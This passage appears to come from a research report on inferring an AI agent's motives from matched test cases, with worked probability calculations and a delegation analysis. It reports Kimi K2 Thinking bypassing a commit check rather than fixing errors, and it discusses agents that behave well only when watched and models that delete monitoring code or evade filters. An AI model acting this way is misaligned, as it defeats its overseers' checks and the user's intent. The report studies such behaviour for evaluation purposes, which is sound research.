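A weak decision-maker will make mistakes in all three versions. An agent that wants speed will go wrong mainly in the first. In the last, a software quirk makes backing up the quicker route. This version is needed to distinguish an agent that wants speed from one that upgrades out of habit, much as Llama favoured the letter A.

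The matched cases should be about equally difficult, with similar logs, numbers of options and amounts at stake. Otherwise a weak agent might do worse where the aims favor different actions only because those cases are harder. The matched cases should also be realistic. Gerson and Aditya warn in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* that test environments can be contrived in many ways.

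In one investigation, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and commit the change, but existing errors in the library blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi disobeyed its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about someone else's situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it mistakenly thought that was right.

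The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it had something to hide, it would choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but it didn't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, which it defines as knowingly violating the user's intent. Under this report's definition, avoiding work still counts as a rival aim. *Model Incrimination*, which covers this case among six test environments, adds that confounds limit what can be concluded from the lack of evidence of concealment. For example, Kimi might have suspected a test.

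A simpler test might be to run one case many times and see whether the agent always makes the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with several models, taking at least 30 samples of most questions. They divided the error into bias, the part that stays the same across samples, and variance, the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistently on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of very capable AIs may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

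Inconsistent choices are some evidence against a strong rival aim, though an agent that weighs speed against the company's good may also choose inconsistently when the two nearly balance. Consistent choices are poor evidence of such an aim, since Llama consistently preferred the letter A and Gemma consistently preferred buttons it had tried.

### Twelve passes in twenty

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the investigator runs 20 cases in which the aims would lead to different actions, and the agent picks the action that is best for the company in 12 of them. She compares three hypotheses about how often the agent would pick that action.

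| Hypothesis | Picks the company's best action | Chance of exactly 12 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 0.036% |
| Weak decision-maker | 60% | 18% |
| Rival aim | 20% | 0.0087% |

A particular sequence of 12 passes and 8 fails has probability 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸ for the faithful agent, 0.6¹² × 0.4⁸ for the weak agent and 0.2¹² × 0.8⁸ for the agent with the rival aim. The result therefore favours the weak agent by about 500 to 1 over the faithful one and about 2,000 to 1 over the one with the rival aim.

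To get the odds that the agent is weak, she has to combine these ratios with how likely she thought each hypothesis was beforehand. If she had given the faithful hypothesis 98% and each of the other two 1%, she should now think the agent about 84% likely to be weak. These starting probabilities should depend on the agent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of suspicious behaviour by deployed AI systems, acknowledges that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred. It predicts that limited ability will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

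The calculation also assumes that the three rates are right. If an agent with the rival aim would pick the company's best action 40% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio falls from 2,000 to about 5. She could estimate the rates by running the same cases on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have the rival aim, though an aim acquired by accident might affect a model's choices differently.

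Another assumption is that the cases are independent. If the 20 cases are five situations, each worded four ways, and the agent responds the same way to every wording, the investigator has only three passes in five. The ratios are then 4.7 and 6.8. This worry is realistic because errors cluster on certain cases. On 141 cases in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, all 14 competent fast models had every measured fact right but chose wrongly. Each model chose correctly on 74% to 94% of the cases that none of the others failed in this way, but on at most 16% of the cases that all the others did. So a weak agent's pass rate isn't 60% on every case, and the investigator should run her cases on other models too, because failing a case that nearly every model fails is little evidence about one model's motives.

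All three hypotheses may also be wrong. Suppose the agent passed 18 of 20 matched cases in which the aims agree. We would expect a faithful agent or one with the rival aim to pass about 90% of these cases, and a weak agent 60%. The result therefore favors each of the other two readings over the weak one by about 92 to 1, which cuts the weak reading's advantage to about 5 to 1 over the faithful reading and 22 to 1 over the rival aim. But none of the three now fits both results well. An agent that passes 60% of the time when the aims differ and 90% when they agree would fit much better, and giving partial weight to speed could produce that pattern.

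An agent might also serve the company only when it thinks someone is watching. Which 12 it passed would then matter more than the count. The investigator should write down such hypotheses before seeing the results, because afterwards she can always find some feature that separates the passes from the failures.

### Acting on the verdict

Even a confident verdict about the agent's motive does not settle whether the company should keep using it. In a paper presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Herrmann and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it. They prove that a principal should hand over every possible decision to an agent whose values may differ from hers only if its preferences match those she would have after learning its beliefs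 and utilities. An agent with a rival aim fails this condition if the aim reverses even one of those preferences. The proof assumes that the agent maximises its own expected utility, so it does not cover agents that are poor decision-makers.

For a limited range of decisions, better information can make up for different values. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. On her own, she should always open it, because its average value is 2. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, but he is equally likely to value opening it 4 more or 3 less than Alice does.

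| Who decides | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, if he shared her values | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 1.92 |

Bob's knowledge raises her average payoff by 0.33, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues use a scoring rule instead of average payoffs, but reach the same conclusion. If Bob valued opening the box only 2 more or 1 less than she does, her average payoff would be 2.17 and she should let him decide. A failed regret test is therefore not always a reason to stop using an agent.

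The same reasoning applies to the server. Suppose the aims lead to different choices in 1 decision in 10 and to the same choice in the rest. A wrong choice has a regret of 5.8 when the aims differ and 2.04 when they agree. With pass rates like those above, the company loses the following amounts per decision on average.

| Agent | When the aims part | When they agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
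| Weak decision-maker | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Rival aim | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

If the agent saves the company 2 per decision in staff time, all three are worth using, and the weak one is the worst. But this assumes a fixed range of decisions. An agent's reach can give it better opportunities than its principal has. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Bob can open valuable boxes that Alice can't. An agent's reach can also give it opportunities that are much worse for the principal. If 1 decision in 1,000 let the agent with the rival aim gain speed in a way that lost the company 5,000, and the agent always took that chance, the company would lose another 5 per decision on average. Twenty ordinary server cases would provide almost no evidence of how often such chances arise, and an agent that behaved well during tests might take them only later.

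The cause of a failure also affects which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that if a model deleted monitoring code out of confusion, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that did it deliberately would find a way around the filter. If the agent is just weak at making decisions, the company could even keep using its beliefs and have ordinary code make the final choice, as long as someone can write down the rules for choosing. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, ordinary code that applied the rules to JEV's own answers chose correctly 99.6% of the time.
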